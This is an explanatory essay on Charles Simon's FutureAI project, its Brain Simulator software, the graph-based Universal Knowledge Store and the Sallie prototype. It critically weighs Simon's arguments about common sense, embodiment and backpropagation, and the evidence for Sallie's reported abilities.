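# Charles Simon's FutureAI program for common-sense artificial general intelligence and the Sallie prototype

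## What FutureAI set out to build

The American software developer and entrepreneur Charles Simon founded the company FutureAI in 2019 to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as an artificial intelligence able to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can" (VentureBeat, *Charles Simon, FutureAI*). The company began with what Simon calls common sense, which is what a three-year-old knows about objects, space, time, and cause and effect, and left adult expertise for later. Its main product is a free, open-source program called Brain Simulator. An artificial entity called Sallie runs on the software to demonstrate it, and stores what she learns in a graph called the Universal Knowledge Store. A membership organisation, the Future AI Society, now continues the project.

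Simon came to the subject through engineering software. His company Vectron Graphics worked on the computer-aided design of printed circuit boards, and he wrote a guide to the field, *Computer Aided Design of Printed Circuits* (1987). In *AGI Neuron Simulators and More with Charles Simon*, an episode of the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, he recalled being intrigued that the layout algorithms of the time bore very little resemblance to how human designers worked. He also developed one of the first paperless electroencephalographs, machines that record brain waves through electrodes on the head. Most of what the electrodes pick up is noise. To test hearing, a technician plays clicks into earphones, and the software aligns thousands of recordings to the moment of the click and averages them, which cancels the noise and leaves the response of the hearing pathway.

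This work left Simon curious about what neurons are good for. In 1988 he wrote the first Brain Simulator, which simulated 1,200 neurons. He says that was enough to play with but too few for much calculation. He started on Brain Simulator II in 2017, and in 2018 published the theory behind it as a book, *Will Computers Revolt?* He argues in it that the human mind consists of a fairly small number of algorithms running across billions of neurons, and that building an AGI has to start with a robot. Simon said in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI* that he founded the company to demonstrate and prove the book's principles.

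### The child with the blocks

Simon gave the fullest version of the argument in *Development Philosophy Behind AGI* (September 2021), which considers what a three-year-old learns by playing with blocks. The child learns that blocks continue to exist, that they are solid and so cannot fall through one another, and that round blocks roll but square ones don't. The child also learns something about the passage of time by seeing that a stack has to be built before it can fall down. Meanwhile, the child picks up the language spoken nearby and uses it to describe all this.

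Simon thinks the AI programs of the day lacked the idea of a thing that exists, stays more or less permanent and obeys basic physics. In *Can AGI take the next step toward genuine intelligence?*, he wrote that an image-recognition program treats pictures of blocks as just different arrangements of pixels, and that a voice assistant such as Alexa has only words.

He attributes the difference to the child's circumstances. A child sees and feels a block, and so knows it as more than an appearance or a name. The child can also pick it up and move it. Above all, the child has an internal mental model, a running record of what is nearby and where, including things out of sight and out of reach. This model makes planning possible because the child can imagine an action before taking it. In the AI Time Journal interview, Simon expresses such a thought as "If I do this, that will happen." The child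 also relates each new thing to everything already learned, a job Simon gives to the Universal Knowledge Store.

Simon's idea of common sense is mostly physical. Simon (2021), in *The search for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, lists cause and effect, gravity, spatial relationships and the passage of time. Other researchers define common sense more broadly. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California, whom Transform Industry's *Think like a child* discusses alongside Simon, includes naive physics but also social abilities, such as managing expectations and reasoning about other people's emotions. Three-year-olds have some of these social abilities too, and it is hard to see how a machine would learn them from playing with blocks.

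Simon concedes that a toddler's abilities have little immediate commercial use. He starts there because, he argues, any three-year-old has the capacity to become a four-year-old, and so on up to adult thinking. His plan relies heavily on the same being true of software. But a program could match a three-year-old at every game with blocks and still lack that capacity, particularly if its programmers had supplied the skills one at a time.

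FutureAI planned to work that way to some extent. On the Adventures in Machine Learning podcast, Simon estimated that the program would take perhaps three years to write, three more to reach the level of a three-year-old, and another twenty to gain enough experience to be useful. The company takes shortcuts to avoid waiting 25 years to find out whether an idea was right. The brain probably uses tens of millions of neurons to judge depth with two eyes, while a programmer can do the same job in two or three lines of trigonometry. Brain Simulator II therefore lets developers attach ordinary code, in units called modules, to any cluster of its simulated neurons.

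Simon acknowledged the gamble in AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), saying the question was whether all these shortcuts would merge into something like general intelligence. He hopes they will because the brain seems to apply a few basic functions to many different problems. If one piece of code can be used to learn a maze, move an object and learn a command, that is some evidence that software can do the same.

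Simon also argues from genetics. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of data, and he guesses that 1% to 10% of it describes the structure of the brain. At the low end, the whole design would fit into 7.5 megabytes, a manageable size for a computer program. This is a loose bound at best, because the percentage is speculative and the megabyte count leaves out the chemistry of the living cells in which DNA works. Even a short program might be hard to find, and Simon said on the podcast that "we just don't know what to write."

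### Why the machine would need a body

A child learns about time and cause and effect by doing things and seeing what happens. Simon therefore told AI Time Journal that an AGI can never learn about them outside a physical environment, real or simulated. On the Adventures in Machine Learning podcast, he called it "inconceivable" that a general intelligence could come from learning about words alone, since what words mean has something to do with the real world. He said the purpose of FutureAI's robot was to give the AGI the input that comes from moving around, not to have a cool robot.

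In Simon's view, the machine needs its body only while it learns. Afterwards, he said, an engineer can turn off the robot and the knowledge will remain, just as a person wearing a blindfold still understands what seeing is. He had already written in August 2021 that developers could clone the ability to "static hardware" without losing the understanding. If he is right, developers would need to pay for a robot mainly for the first machine, and could then copy what it learned to any number of stationary computers.

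The blindfold comparison supports half of this. People who have seen keep their understanding of sight when they cover their eyes, and a machine would plausibly keep what it had learned in the same way. But someone who puts on a blindfold has already had years of seeing, so the comparison doesn't show whether a mind could reach that understanding by another route. Simon rules out other routes because he finds them inconceivable, and his own plan weakens that argument a little. If an engineer can copy the understanding between computers as data, then in principle an engineer could also write the data by hand, or derive it from another source, and skip the robot. It seems easier to defend the weaker claim that acting on objects may be the most practical way to acquire this knowledge, whether or not it is the only one.

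Allowing a simulated body also weakens the requirement. Round blocks roll in a simulator because a programmer coded them to, and a learner there can discover only the physics its programmers put in. There were still good practical reasons to start with simulation. Simon (2019), in *Brain Simulator II Technology Comes to Life*, explained that two- and three-dimensional simulated worlds would reduce the initial complexity and make tests repeatable. He expected the prototype to learn all it could in two dimensions, then learn about gravity and time in a three-dimensional simulator, and only then enter the real world, whose variability he thinks calls for robotics. In May 2021 all the input still came from simulators, as he acknowledged in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II* (2021).

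### From company to society

In *FutureAI Startup Formed* (2019), Simon announced the company on 14 August 2019 as a privately funded venture based in Washington, D.C. A week later he announced Brain Simulator II and promised to release it by the end of the year. AIwire published the company's launch announcement, *FutureAI Launches Brain Simulator II* (2020), on 22 April 2020, when the software had more than 20 types of module.

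Two weeks later, on 6 May, AI Time Journal published its first interview with Simon. He described FutureAI as a not-for-profit development company, which he considered the best vehicle for such long-term work. He also treated the central idea as untested, with two "huge unknowns": whether a system that can play with blocks would learn to reason and plan as a child does, and whether its abilities would transfer to AGI more generally.

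A guidebook to the software, *Brain Simulator II: The Guide for Creating Artificial General Intelligence*, followed on 5 May 2021. PRWeb's *AI Expert Charles Simon Publishes Guide for Creating Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) announced it. Version 1.0 of the program came out on 19 May. In PRWeb's *Brain Simulator II v1.0 Release Adds Features to Speed Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), the company said the release included more than 50 modules and applications.

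By the start of 2022 the venture looked like an ordinary startup, though it is unclear whether it had ever legally been a not-for-profit. FutureAI (2022) announced on 12 January that it had raised $2 million in an initial funding round to expand its team and speed up development. FinSMEs (2022) reported the next day that the company had not disclosed its backers. In July 2022 the company, now spelling its name Future AI, launched Sallie as a prototype with mobile sensors and invited outsiders to sign up for a beta test in the last quarter of the year. It again mentioned $2 million in recent funding, presumably from the January round.

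That December, Future AI opened an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had recently given a grant to the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) project at Temple University, and it intended to merge NARS's methods of reasoning, learning and planning into its own graph-based design.

The Future AI Society (2024) introduced itself on 2 April 2024, with Simon as founder. It operates online, with free and paid memberships. The Society called itself "member-supported" in the announcement and also describes itself as non-profit on its code page, Future AI Society's *BrainSim3*, so the project has returned to an arrangement similar to the one Simon described in 2020. The software had changed more than the organization. Brain Simulator II simulates spiking neurons, model nerve cells that accumulate charge and emit a pulse when they pass a threshold. Brain Simulator III has the Universal Knowledge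 Store at its centre, surrounded by independent software agents. Its successor, Brain Simulator Thought, uses a reworked version of the store. On an undated page, Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought*, the developers say the initial upload is still in progress and list testing and documentation as open items.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nearly everything known about the program comes from Simon or his organisations. The only scholarly source is a short paper, *New Brain Simulator II Open-Source Software* (Simon, 2020), which presented the program at that year's conference on AGI. The abstract describes a design that joins spiking neurons to symbolic code and gives a virtual entity binocular vision, touch and spoken input, but it contains no test results. The citation database Dimensions has counted six citations of the paper, which suggests that few other researchers have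 built on it.

Simon's trade-press articles and interviews are much more plentiful, and they are the best guide to what he was trying to do and why. He is sometimes frank in them, as when he told AI Time Journal that the team was writing experimental code that led to numerous dead ends. But they are a developer's account of his own work, so they are limited evidence of what the software can do.

The press releases need to be read with more caution. In the version 1.0 announcement on PRWeb, the company summed up its modules as "the ability to understand, learn, and respond to any intellectual task" that a human can do, which is how it defines AGI. In the next sentence, it conceded that the system worked with a small number of objects and words. The company also quoted an analyst at the research firm IDC in its Sallie launch release, but she was talking about progress in the field and did not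 mention Sallie.

The public code is potentially the strongest evidence, since anyone with the skill can read it, run it and check whether the program has a described ability. Searches of the web, research papers and news for Simon and his projects by name found no independent evaluation, though a few outsiders have commented. The programmer Ciro Santilli wrote that the project sometimes felt "scammy" and sometimes "fun and right", and wondered whether ordinary programming languages would handle some brain functions more easily and faster than simulated neurons. A 2021 Transform Industry article was sympathetic to Simon's reasoning but reported no trial of the software.

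## The knowledge store and the argument for it

Simon explained the design of Brain Simulator II in a conference paper, essays and interviews, and the Future AI Society describes the later versions on its code pages. These sources show how he intends the software to work, and readers can check whether his reasons for the design are sound. In 2020 Simon told AI Time Journal that the simulator processed 2.5 billion synapses per second on one desktop machine, but neither he nor the Society gives measurements of how well the knowledge store works.

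### Neurons below, code above

In his 2020 AGI conference paper, Simon describes Brain Simulator II as having two layers, a large array of simple simulated neurons and a set of modules that group some of those neurons and are backed by custom software. The basic neuron follows the "integrate and fire" model (Simon, 2020, *Introducing Brain Simulator II*). When a spike arrives at a synapse, the synapse adds its weight to the receiving neuron's charge. A neuron that reaches its threshold fires and starts accumulating charge again.

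Simon gives examples of spiking neurons with a threshold of 1 in KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part Two* (2022). A neuron with one input of weight 0.25 fires on every fourth incoming spike. Another has two inputs, weighted 0.5 and −0.5. It never fires if their spikes alternate, because each negative spike cancels the positive one before it, but if two positive spikes arrive first, it fires on the second. The perceptron, the unit in an ordinary neural network, multiplies each input's average value by its weight and adds the results, which gives zero in both cases. A spiking neuron's output can therefore depend on the order of its inputs, unlike a perceptron's.

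In the upper layer, some modules handle vision, hearing or movement, and others simulate an environment. Many are shortcuts of the kind Simon defends. For example, when a person turns around, the brain keeps track of the objects now behind them. Simon attributes this to vast arrays of "grid cells", neurons that help to map space, but a module does the same tracking with a few lines of trigonometry. He told AI Time Journal that modules also get around problems nobody knows how to solve in neurons, such as depth perception.

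Simon nevertheless calls biological plausibility a guiding principle. For instance, the Universal Knowledge Store (UKS) does not represent words as strings of characters, because a brain doesn't. Simon first used simulated neurons to build a simple knowledge graph, a set of items joined by labelled relationships, but he later wrote the UKS itself as a code module. By then the neurons mattered more as evidence of what kind of memory a brain could have than as working parts.

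### Could a brain run backpropagation?

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. It compares the output with the right answer, then works back through the layers and adjusts each connection in proportion to its share of the error. Simon argues that a brain can't do this. *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part One* (KDnuggets, 2022), the first in his nine-part series on the subject, starts with the slowness of neurons, which fire at most about 250 times a second, or once every 4 milliseconds. If the number of spikes in 40 milliseconds represents a value, that value can only be a whole number from 0 to 10. Distinguishing 100 values would take about 400 milliseconds, too long for a brain that has to pass signals through several stages and still react quickly. Simon concludes that backpropagation would fail in a brain because it depends on very small differences between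 values.

He considers some ways around the limit in *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 4* (KDnuggets, 2022). The gap between two spikes could carry the same eleven values in 14 milliseconds, but noise can shift a spike by as much as a millisecond. A group of neurons could also represent a value by how many of them fire, as the nerves in a fingertip do under pressure. This is fast but needs many neurons. By his count, an image of a million points in 1,000 possible colours would need a billion neurons, but the human visual cortex has 140 million.

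This count uses 1,000 neurons for each point, and each neuron fires only once. A brain could instead count the spikes of a group of neurons over 40 milliseconds. Simon guesses elsewhere that the brain devotes about 100 neurons to each concept. If each can emit up to 10 spikes, the total can take 1,001 values. Noise would blur many of these values together, as it would the eleven values of a single neuron. Ten values may be enough for some purposes, since engineers routinely compress trained networks to 4-bit numbers, which have 16 values. Training usually needs more precise numbers because many small adjustments have to add up.

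Simon's better argument is about where a brain would store those adjustments. In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 6* (2022), he explains that the only mechanism we are sure of for changing a synapse depends on the two neurons it connects. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. Setting a synapse to one of 256 levels could take 256 pairs of spikes, or about a second. Real measurements also vary widely, and using the synapse would change it again. Simon therefore proposes that a synapse stores a single bit, and that its weight reflects how important the bit is and how easily the brain will forget it. In KDnuggets' *The Inescapable Conclusion* (2022), he says the biggest problem is that backpropagation must set specific synapses to specific weights, and no known mechanism in the brain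 does this.

Many researchers have had similar doubts. In a 2019 lecture at MIT, Ajemian called the cerebral cortex the part of the brain least likely to use supervised learning, which relies on a teaching signal. The cerebellum has fibres that seem to carry such a signal, but the cortex has nothing similar. According to Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, recognised in 1989 that it was biologically implausible.

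Hinton later looked for a version of backpropagation that a brain could use. With Lillicrap and colleagues, he argued in *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020) that feedback connections might push neurons towards a better pattern of activity. Each synapse could then learn from the resulting change in the neurons it connects, so nothing outside would have to set its weight. In *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning Beyond Backpropagation* (2024), Song and colleagues proposed that neurons first settle into the activity that learning should produce, and that synapses then change to preserve it. Both ideas work in simulated networks, but nobody has shown that the cortex uses either.

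Simon is probably right that the brain doesn't run textbook backpropagation, but whether it runs something similar is an open question. He treats that question as settled in a video transcribed in InfoCaptor's *From Dogs to Consciousness*. He lists techniques, including predictive coding (which is closely related to Song's proposal), that he says neurons can't implement directly, and concludes that the only structure left is the graph. His argument holds only if he has listed every alternative and ruled each one out. It also has little bearing on machines, which don't have slow neurons. Simon said on the podcast that neural networks might produce general intelligence, though he expects a graph to be far more efficient.

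### Learning that foo is a colour

Simon also has a more direct argument for the graph. He said on Adventures in Machine Learning that if you tell someone foo is a colour, they can immediately include it when asked to name some colours, even though they heard the fact only once and the question goes from colour to foo rather than from foo to colour. He argues that machine learning could not absorb the fact so quickly because it learns through many small adjustments. He infers that the mind is mostly a graph with two-way links.

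Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, can do the same thing. If the prompt states that foo is a colour, an LLM can include foo when asked to list colours. It does this without changing its connection weights, by referring back to the prompt as it writes. A person might likewise hold a recent sentence in mind and search it, so reversing a fact quickly doesn't show that the fact has been stored in a graph.

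Facts learned in training have been harder to reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "X composed Y" and found that they couldn't name the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. These results gave some support to Simon's view that such networks lack two-way links. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) then reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. The failure therefore came at least partly from word order in the training data, and a network can get better at reversing facts without an explicit graph.

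Human memory doesn't always work in both directions either. Simon points out that most people can say their phone number but can't say it backwards. He suggests that each digit points to the next, with no pointer back. A graph can represent this with some one-way links. But if the theory allows two-way links wherever people can reverse a fact and one-way links wherever they can't, neither result is much evidence for it.

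Almost any kind of memory is also a graph in some sense, since even a neural network is a set of units joined by connections. Simon makes the more specific claim that particular clusters of neurons represent particular things. To support it, he divides the brain's energy use by the energy of a spike in *Efficiency Spells the Difference Between Biological Neurons and Their Artificial Counterparts* (KDnuggets, 2022), and calculates that the average neuron fires only once every two seconds. Neurons for sight and hearing are busy almost all the time, so many others must hardly ever fire. He reasons that a neuron representing your grandmother probably fires only when you think about her. But neurons would also fire infrequently if each memory were a pattern across a small group of neurons and every neuron took part in many patterns.

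Simon conceded on the podcast that we don't know the brain is organised as a graph, but in the later video he called the graph "the only possible model of knowledge in the human brain." He added that people retrieve facts in a fraction of a second, and that an expert answers questions as fast as anyone else despite knowing more. Both observations favour a memory that can be searched efficiently, as graphs and some other designs can be.

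### How many things fit in a brain

If each concept has its own group of neurons, called a node, the most concepts a brain can hold is its number of neurons divided by the number in each node. Simon's simulated node uses eight neurons because synapses run one way and a reverse link needs extra neurons. Brain cells die all the time without any obvious loss of knowledge, so he guesses that real nodes have spare capacity and use about 100 neurons. The neocortex, where he believes thinking happens, has 16 billion neurons, so it could hold at most 160 million nodes. He says these would fit on a desktop computer with a terabyte of memory.

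The result depends directly on the guess:

| Neurons per node | Maximum number of nodes | Share of one terabyte per node |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 (Simon's simulated node) | 2 billion | 500 bytes |
| 100 (Simon's guess) | 160 million | 6,250 bytes |
| 1,000 | 16 million | 62,500 bytes |

Simon's published figures have varied too. In 2020 he put the limit at about a hundred million nodes in a KDnuggets essay and told AI Time Journal that a mind could perhaps learn "tens of millions of things." He says he may be wrong by a factor of ten, in which case the graph might need a server rack. That margin seems reasonable, because 500 bytes would leave little room for a concept with many links, but a larger machine could easily provide more.

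He also makes an estimate by counting what people know. Someone might know 30,000 or 40,000 words, perhaps 100,000 things and a thousand faces. Simon easily reaches a million this way but finds it hard to reach a hundred million. The items he names leave out most memories of particular events and places, which would be much harder to count.

The division wouldn't work at all if concepts shared neurons. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000. Most of these groups would overlap too much to be useful as separate memories, but the number of neurons would no longer set such a simple limit. A brain also does more than store information. Dettmers (2015) argues that proteins and local electrical potentials process a lot of information in a neuron even when it isn't firing. If so, a desktop could store everything a person knows and still have far less computing power than a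 brain.

### What the store contains

The UKS calls its items Things and the links between them Relationships. A Relationship has a source, a target and a type, as in Fido (source) is-a (type) dog (target). The type is also a Thing, so a user can add new types and describe them like any other Thing. Labels such as "Fido" are there to help programmers. In principle the program identifies a Thing only by its links, just as a neuron has no label inside it. *Enhanced Knowledge Graphs* (2025), an unsigned blog post about the system, adds that the store keeps words separate from their meanings and gives each Relationship a weight representing confidence that it is true.

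Some facts depend on others. For example, Fido can play fetch if the weather is sunny. The UKS represents this dependency with a Clause, which links one Relationship (Fido can play fetch) to another (the weather is sunny).

Most of the economy of the design comes from inheritance with exceptions. An item takes on the attributes of its class unless something more specific overrides them. Suppose a user enters four statements:

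- Dogs have 4 legs.
- Fido is a dog.
- Tripper is a dog.
- Tripper has 3 legs.

When asked how many legs Fido has, the program finds no number recorded for Fido, follows the is-a link up to dog and answers 4, so it doesn't need to store the number separately for Fido. The 3 legs recorded for Tripper override the 4 inherited from dog. If dogs have fur, Tripper still inherits it, so the program also has to recognise that having 3 legs conflicts with having 4 but not with having fur.

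Simon uses toes to show how a new fact about a category extends to its members. If you learn that dogs typically have 18 toes, you assume that Fido does. The same rule would also give Tripper 18 toes, which is wrong because Tripper has only three legs. To correct this, the store would need another exception for Tripper or a rule connecting toes to legs. Inheritance saves the program from storing many facts, but someone or something still has to supply the connections between them.

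### When two classes disagree

Tripper's case is easy because an individual is more specific than its class. Researchers in default logic, the study of rules that hold unless something overrides them, use a harder example called the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. Neither class contains the other, so specificity can't settle whether he was a pacifist. The cautious approach is for a program to draw no conclusion, and a bolder one is to pick an answer while treating the opposite as equally reasonable.

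The Future AI Society says Brain Simulator III can handle "nebulous and/or conflicting information", but its description gives no rule for a case like this. Yousifus, an outside developer, promises confidence scores and knowledge that expires in *BrainSimY*, an extension of the program, but gives no rule either. The weights could break a tie if one statement had a higher weight than the other. But Simon told AI Time Journal that a weight grows stronger the more you think about something, and a familiar claim isn't necessarily true. If the program kept the first answer it found, the result might depend on the order in which a user had entered the facts. Anyone with the software could test this by entering the Nixon statements twice, in opposite orders.

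### Agents that tidy the graph

Simon wants the graph to reorganise itself as it learns. *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* gives this job to agents, small programs that work on the store. One agent might find that Fido, Rover and Spot all have tails and move that attribute up to the class "dog". When the system later learns that Rex is a dog, it will assume that Rex has a tail. Another creates classes. In the video, Simon imagines one finding that guitars, violins and ukuleles all have strings, necks and tuning pegs, and grouping them before it has a name for stringed instruments. Others create individuals from a class or prune information that is no longer useful.

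These agents would do much of what people mean by learning from experience, so their criteria matter. Simon doesn't say how an agent would determine that three dogs with tails are reasonable grounds for a generalisation but three dogs with red collars aren't. According to the video, the agent also removes the shared attribute from the individual dogs after moving it up. Unless the program keeps a separate record, it can then no longer distinguish Fido's tail, which was observed, from Rex's, which was only inferred. Pruning could also lose information, because if an agent deleted the rarely used fact that Tripper has 3 legs, he would inherit 4 again.

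### Old ideas and a new version

Much of this design is older than Simon's project. Collins and Quillian (1969) proposed that human memory stores a shared attribute once, with the class, and marks exceptions such as an ostrich's inability to fly. The AI frame systems of the 1970s also let an individual override a default. RDF, the Web standard for linked data, records facts as a subject, a relationship and an object, and lets users describe the relationship itself.

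Psychologists also found problems with the hierarchy as a theory of memory. Rips, Shoben and Smith (1973) reported that people confirm that a dog is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a mammal, although the hierarchy places dog closer to mammal. Inheritance may still be a good way to organise a computer's knowledge, but Simon's claim in the video that it mirrors exactly how humans think is too strong.

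His own contribution is more in how he combines these ideas. In Brain Simulator III, modules for vision, language and action all use the same graph, and several can read and change it at once. The program should then be able to use what it learns from watching a ball bounce when it talks about the ball or plans to catch it.

Brain Simulator Thought makes the graph more uniform. The basic unit is now a Thought, and every link is also a Thought, so links can have attributes and other links can point to them. The condition about sunny weather becomes a link between two links. The Future AI Society also describes ThoughtFields, collections of Thoughts that the program assembles to reason about a particular context. Ordered sequences can hold a spelling or a series of actions. Records of single events form traces, which show where knowledge came from and could help the program distinguish observations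 from assumptions.

Before adding anything, the new version searches for equivalent or competing knowledge. Learning then follows a cycle that the developers call "Capture → Compete → Consolidate → Prune." They don't explain what makes one Thought win the competition, though that stage seems like the natural place to settle a case like Nixon's.

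## What Sallie was shown to do

Sallie began as a simulated creature in a flat world. In his 2020 conference paper, Simon says she has two eyes, two appendages for touching things, and a sense of smell, and can move and turn. Her eyes detect colour and give a rough estimate of distance. Touch can't detect colour but measures distance better, so her mental model uses touch to correct the distances her eyes estimate. She also uses the model to plan paths. Programmers supplied all of this, along with a library of basic movements.

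By February 2020 Brain Simulator II had ten small applications, including one for mazes and one for learning to talk. Simon described these and some later demonstrations in the paper, an essay and interviews. His accounts don't include how many attempts Sallie needed or how often she failed, but they make it fairly clear what she learned and what was already in the code.

### Finding a way through a maze

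At the start, Sallie knows nothing about the maze, though she can recognise a landmark whichever way she is facing. As she explores, she stores experience triples, each made up of a situation, an action and an outcome. Simon told AI Time Journal that in a maze the situation is a landmark, the action is the way she turned, and the outcome is the goal or the next landmark she reached. Suppose she explores a small maze from landmark A:

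| Situation | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark A | Turn left | Landmark C |
| Landmark C | Turn right | Back at landmark A |
| Landmark A | Turn right | Landmark B |
| Landmark B | Turn left | Goal |

To reach the goal again from A, Sallie must find a chain of triples that leads there. Simon doesn't describe how the program searches for them, but one simple way is to work backwards from the goal. Turning left at B leads to the goal, and turning right at A leads to B, so she turns right and then left, and avoids C.

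Small errors in movement could gradually make Sallie's estimate of her position inaccurate, so she adjusts her mental model each time she recognises a landmark. According to Simon, she can also learn names for places and return to one when told to.

Sallie learned the layout of the maze, but programmers had supplied the form of the triples and the code for matching landmarks. The maze module took only a few hundred lines of code, Simon told AI Time Journal, because the platform already provided vision, storage and the other senses. It shares a lot of code with a module that learns spoken commands. For commands, the action is one of Sallie's basic movements, and the outcome is an outside signal that marks her response as right or wrong. Simon hoped for this kind of reuse, but a programmer, not Sallie, noticed that the two tasks had the same structure.

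### Pushing a block

Simon had added movable objects by August 2020. An object moves if Sallie pushes it at its centre, and also rotates if she pushes it off-centre. She learns this by experimenting. The situation is her position relative to the object's centre, and the outcome is the motion her push produces.

For example, Sallie might push a block away from her at three different points. A push 2 centimetres left of centre moves it forward and turns it clockwise, a push at the centre moves it straight ahead, and a push 2 centimetres right of centre turns it anticlockwise. These pushes give her three triples. If the goal is to have the block further away and turned slightly clockwise, she can start with the push on the left, compare the block's new position with the goal, and choose again. Once the angle is right, she pushes at the centre until the block reaches the goal position.

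Simon calls this a first step toward understanding cause and effect. That seems fair, because Sallie chooses when and where to push, which gives her better evidence that the push caused the motion than watching would. However, a triple records only what followed an action, so if something else hit the block at the same moment, she would store the combined motion as the result of her push.

### When nothing in memory matches

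If Sallie's next push lands 1 centimetre to the right of centre, it is equally close to two of her stored pushes, which had different results. Averaging them would predict half as much rotation, which is a sensible guess when only one number has changed. But blocks also differ in size, shape, weight and colour. Sallie should usually ignore a change of colour and take account of a change of weight, but she can't learn this from her three triples.

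Simon told AI Time Journal that the key would be finding efficient ways to search the stored situations, so that Sallie can tell when the present one is similar to an earlier one. He expected her to have millions of triples eventually. Speed is probably the smaller part of the problem. If ten numbers describe each situation, comparing a new one with a million others takes about ten million simple steps, which a desktop computer can do in a fraction of a second. Deciding what counts as similar is much harder. Simon thought the same triples might even support a rudimentary game of chess, where moving one pawn by one square can turn the best move into a blunder.

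*Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning*, another paper from the 2020 AGI conference, describes a program that Sheikhlar and colleagues trained to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. When they swapped the effects of the two pushes and changed nothing else, the program took about four times as long to relearn the task as it had taken to learn it, although it only needed to reverse each push. The program used a different learning method from Sallie's, but the same swap would cause trouble for her too, because her old triples would still match the situation perfectly and would all give the wrong answer.

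### Learning words and shapes

In the language application, the Universal Knowledge Store starts with no information about language. Sallie hears a continuous stream of syllables and gradually learns which syllables form words and which words form phrases. In Simon's example, Sallie hears "mɑmiændædi", or "mommy and daddy", and recognises it as a phrase she has learned, which the program labels ph6. The phrase links to three words, w0, w2 and w1, and w0 stands for "mɑmi".

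Simon doesn't explain how Sallie finds the boundaries between words. Repetition may be a clue, since a sequence that appears next to many different sounds is probably a unit. She learns to speak by babbling semi-random syllables and listening to herself. The store has separate neurons for the sounds she hears and the sounds she makes, so babbling presumably lets her connect the two. She can then imitate words and phrases.

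The computer's built-in speech library converted sound into phonemes, the basic units of speech, before Sallie received it. She therefore didn't have to learn, as a child does, that two voices were making the same sound. Other modules link words to what she perceives, since recognising a phrase isn't the same as understanding it, and Simon's paper mentions colours and commands. With the language and maze applications combined, she could answer some questions about what she saw.

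In May 2021 Simon told AI Time Journal that Sallie could now recognise objects regardless of their apparent size, position or orientation. A capital B, for example, is a set of straight and curved segments, some of which touch at the ends. The program stores how the segments relate to one another. Enlarging, moving or turning the letter doesn't change the angles between its parts or their relative lengths, so the same description still fits.

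Sallie can handle shapes at new sizes and angles because programmers chose this way of describing them. The program has to learn only the arrangement of parts that makes a B, and one example might be enough. But a program that ignores orientation completely can't tell a 6 from a 9, because each looks like the other upside down. Simon didn't give an error rate or say how the program handles untidy letters, whose segments are harder to find.

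### The 2022 prototype

Simon said in August 2020 that the team was limiting these problems to a few kinds of objects or a few words, and the company repeated the point when it released version 1.0 in May 2021. In September 2021 Simon added that the prototype couldn't handle multiple activities at once or respond effectively to a complex series of inputs. The first limitation matters for learning about cause and effect because, if Sallie does two things at once, the program needs a way to determine which one produced the result.

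Six months later, FutureAI (2022) made much larger claims, announcing on 15 March that Sallie was now learning from the real world and already had a basic grasp of physical objects, time, and cause and effect. In the same release, the company said it was still moving her to a real-world robotic system. It did not describe a test of her understanding.

Sallie, the prototype that Future AI launched in July 2022, had a central computer as its mind and mobile sensory pods that gathered information from the surroundings. The company said it could see, hear, speak and move. Simon said it could recognise objects, build an internal model, ask questions and take direction "without any initial information". He also said it could infer information about objects it didn't understand, which he described as one-shot learning without labelled data or backpropagation.

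One-shot learning means learning from a single example. Storing a fact after one exposure is easy for a graph, because the program only has to add a link. It is harder to recognise a stored cup when the camera later sees it from behind in poor light. The company didn't say how many objects Sallie could learn this way or how often she recognised them later. "Without any initial information" can't be literally true of the whole system if it relied on modules for vision and speech like those in the simulator. It more likely means that Sallie's knowledge store started with no facts about the room.

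Future AI invited companies and individuals to sign up for a beta test planned for the fourth quarter of 2022, which could have answered some of these questions. Searches found no results from the test, no named users and no video of the prototype at work. Santilli mentions a demonstration video on the company's website, but it shows Brain Simulator II and its graphical editor for neurons. In March 2023, the company still called Sallie a prototype and didn't mention the beta. It quoted an AI Time Journal contributor who wrote that the company believed she would develop an understanding of objects and cause and effect "over time". A year earlier, the company had said she already demonstrated that understanding.

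Sallie then gradually disappeared from the project's public descriptions. The Future AI Society said on a pre-alpha version of its code page for Brain Simulator III that she lived in a simulated world and that the developers had not yet migrated her from a "much larger commercial endeavor". Neither a later version of that page nor the page for Brain Simulator Thought mentions her. The company may have run the beta privately or not at all. There is no public evidence that the 2022 prototype worked as the company described.

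### A billion neurons on a desktop

The company also published a speed test of the simulator. Novus Light's undated article *Brain Simulator II* describes running one billion simulated neurons on a desktop computer with an AMD Threadripper processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. The system processed three billion synapses per second. For comparison, the article's estimate is that the 16 billion neurons in the human neocortex each fire once every six seconds on average, producing about 2.5 billion spikes per second. Simon concluded that "this machine exceeds the processing performance of the human neocortex."

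The two figures measure different things. When a neuron fires, its spike travels to every neuron it connects to, and a simulator has to process each of those synapses separately. The article itself says that a brain neuron has thousands of synapses. The fair comparison is therefore between three billion synapses per second and 2.5 billion spikes multiplied by the number of synapses each spike reaches:

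| Synapses counted per neuron | Synapses the neocortex processes per second | Neocortex compared with the desktop |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 3 billion | Equal |
| 120 | 300 billion | 100 times faster |
| 1,000 | 2.5 trillion | About 830 times faster |
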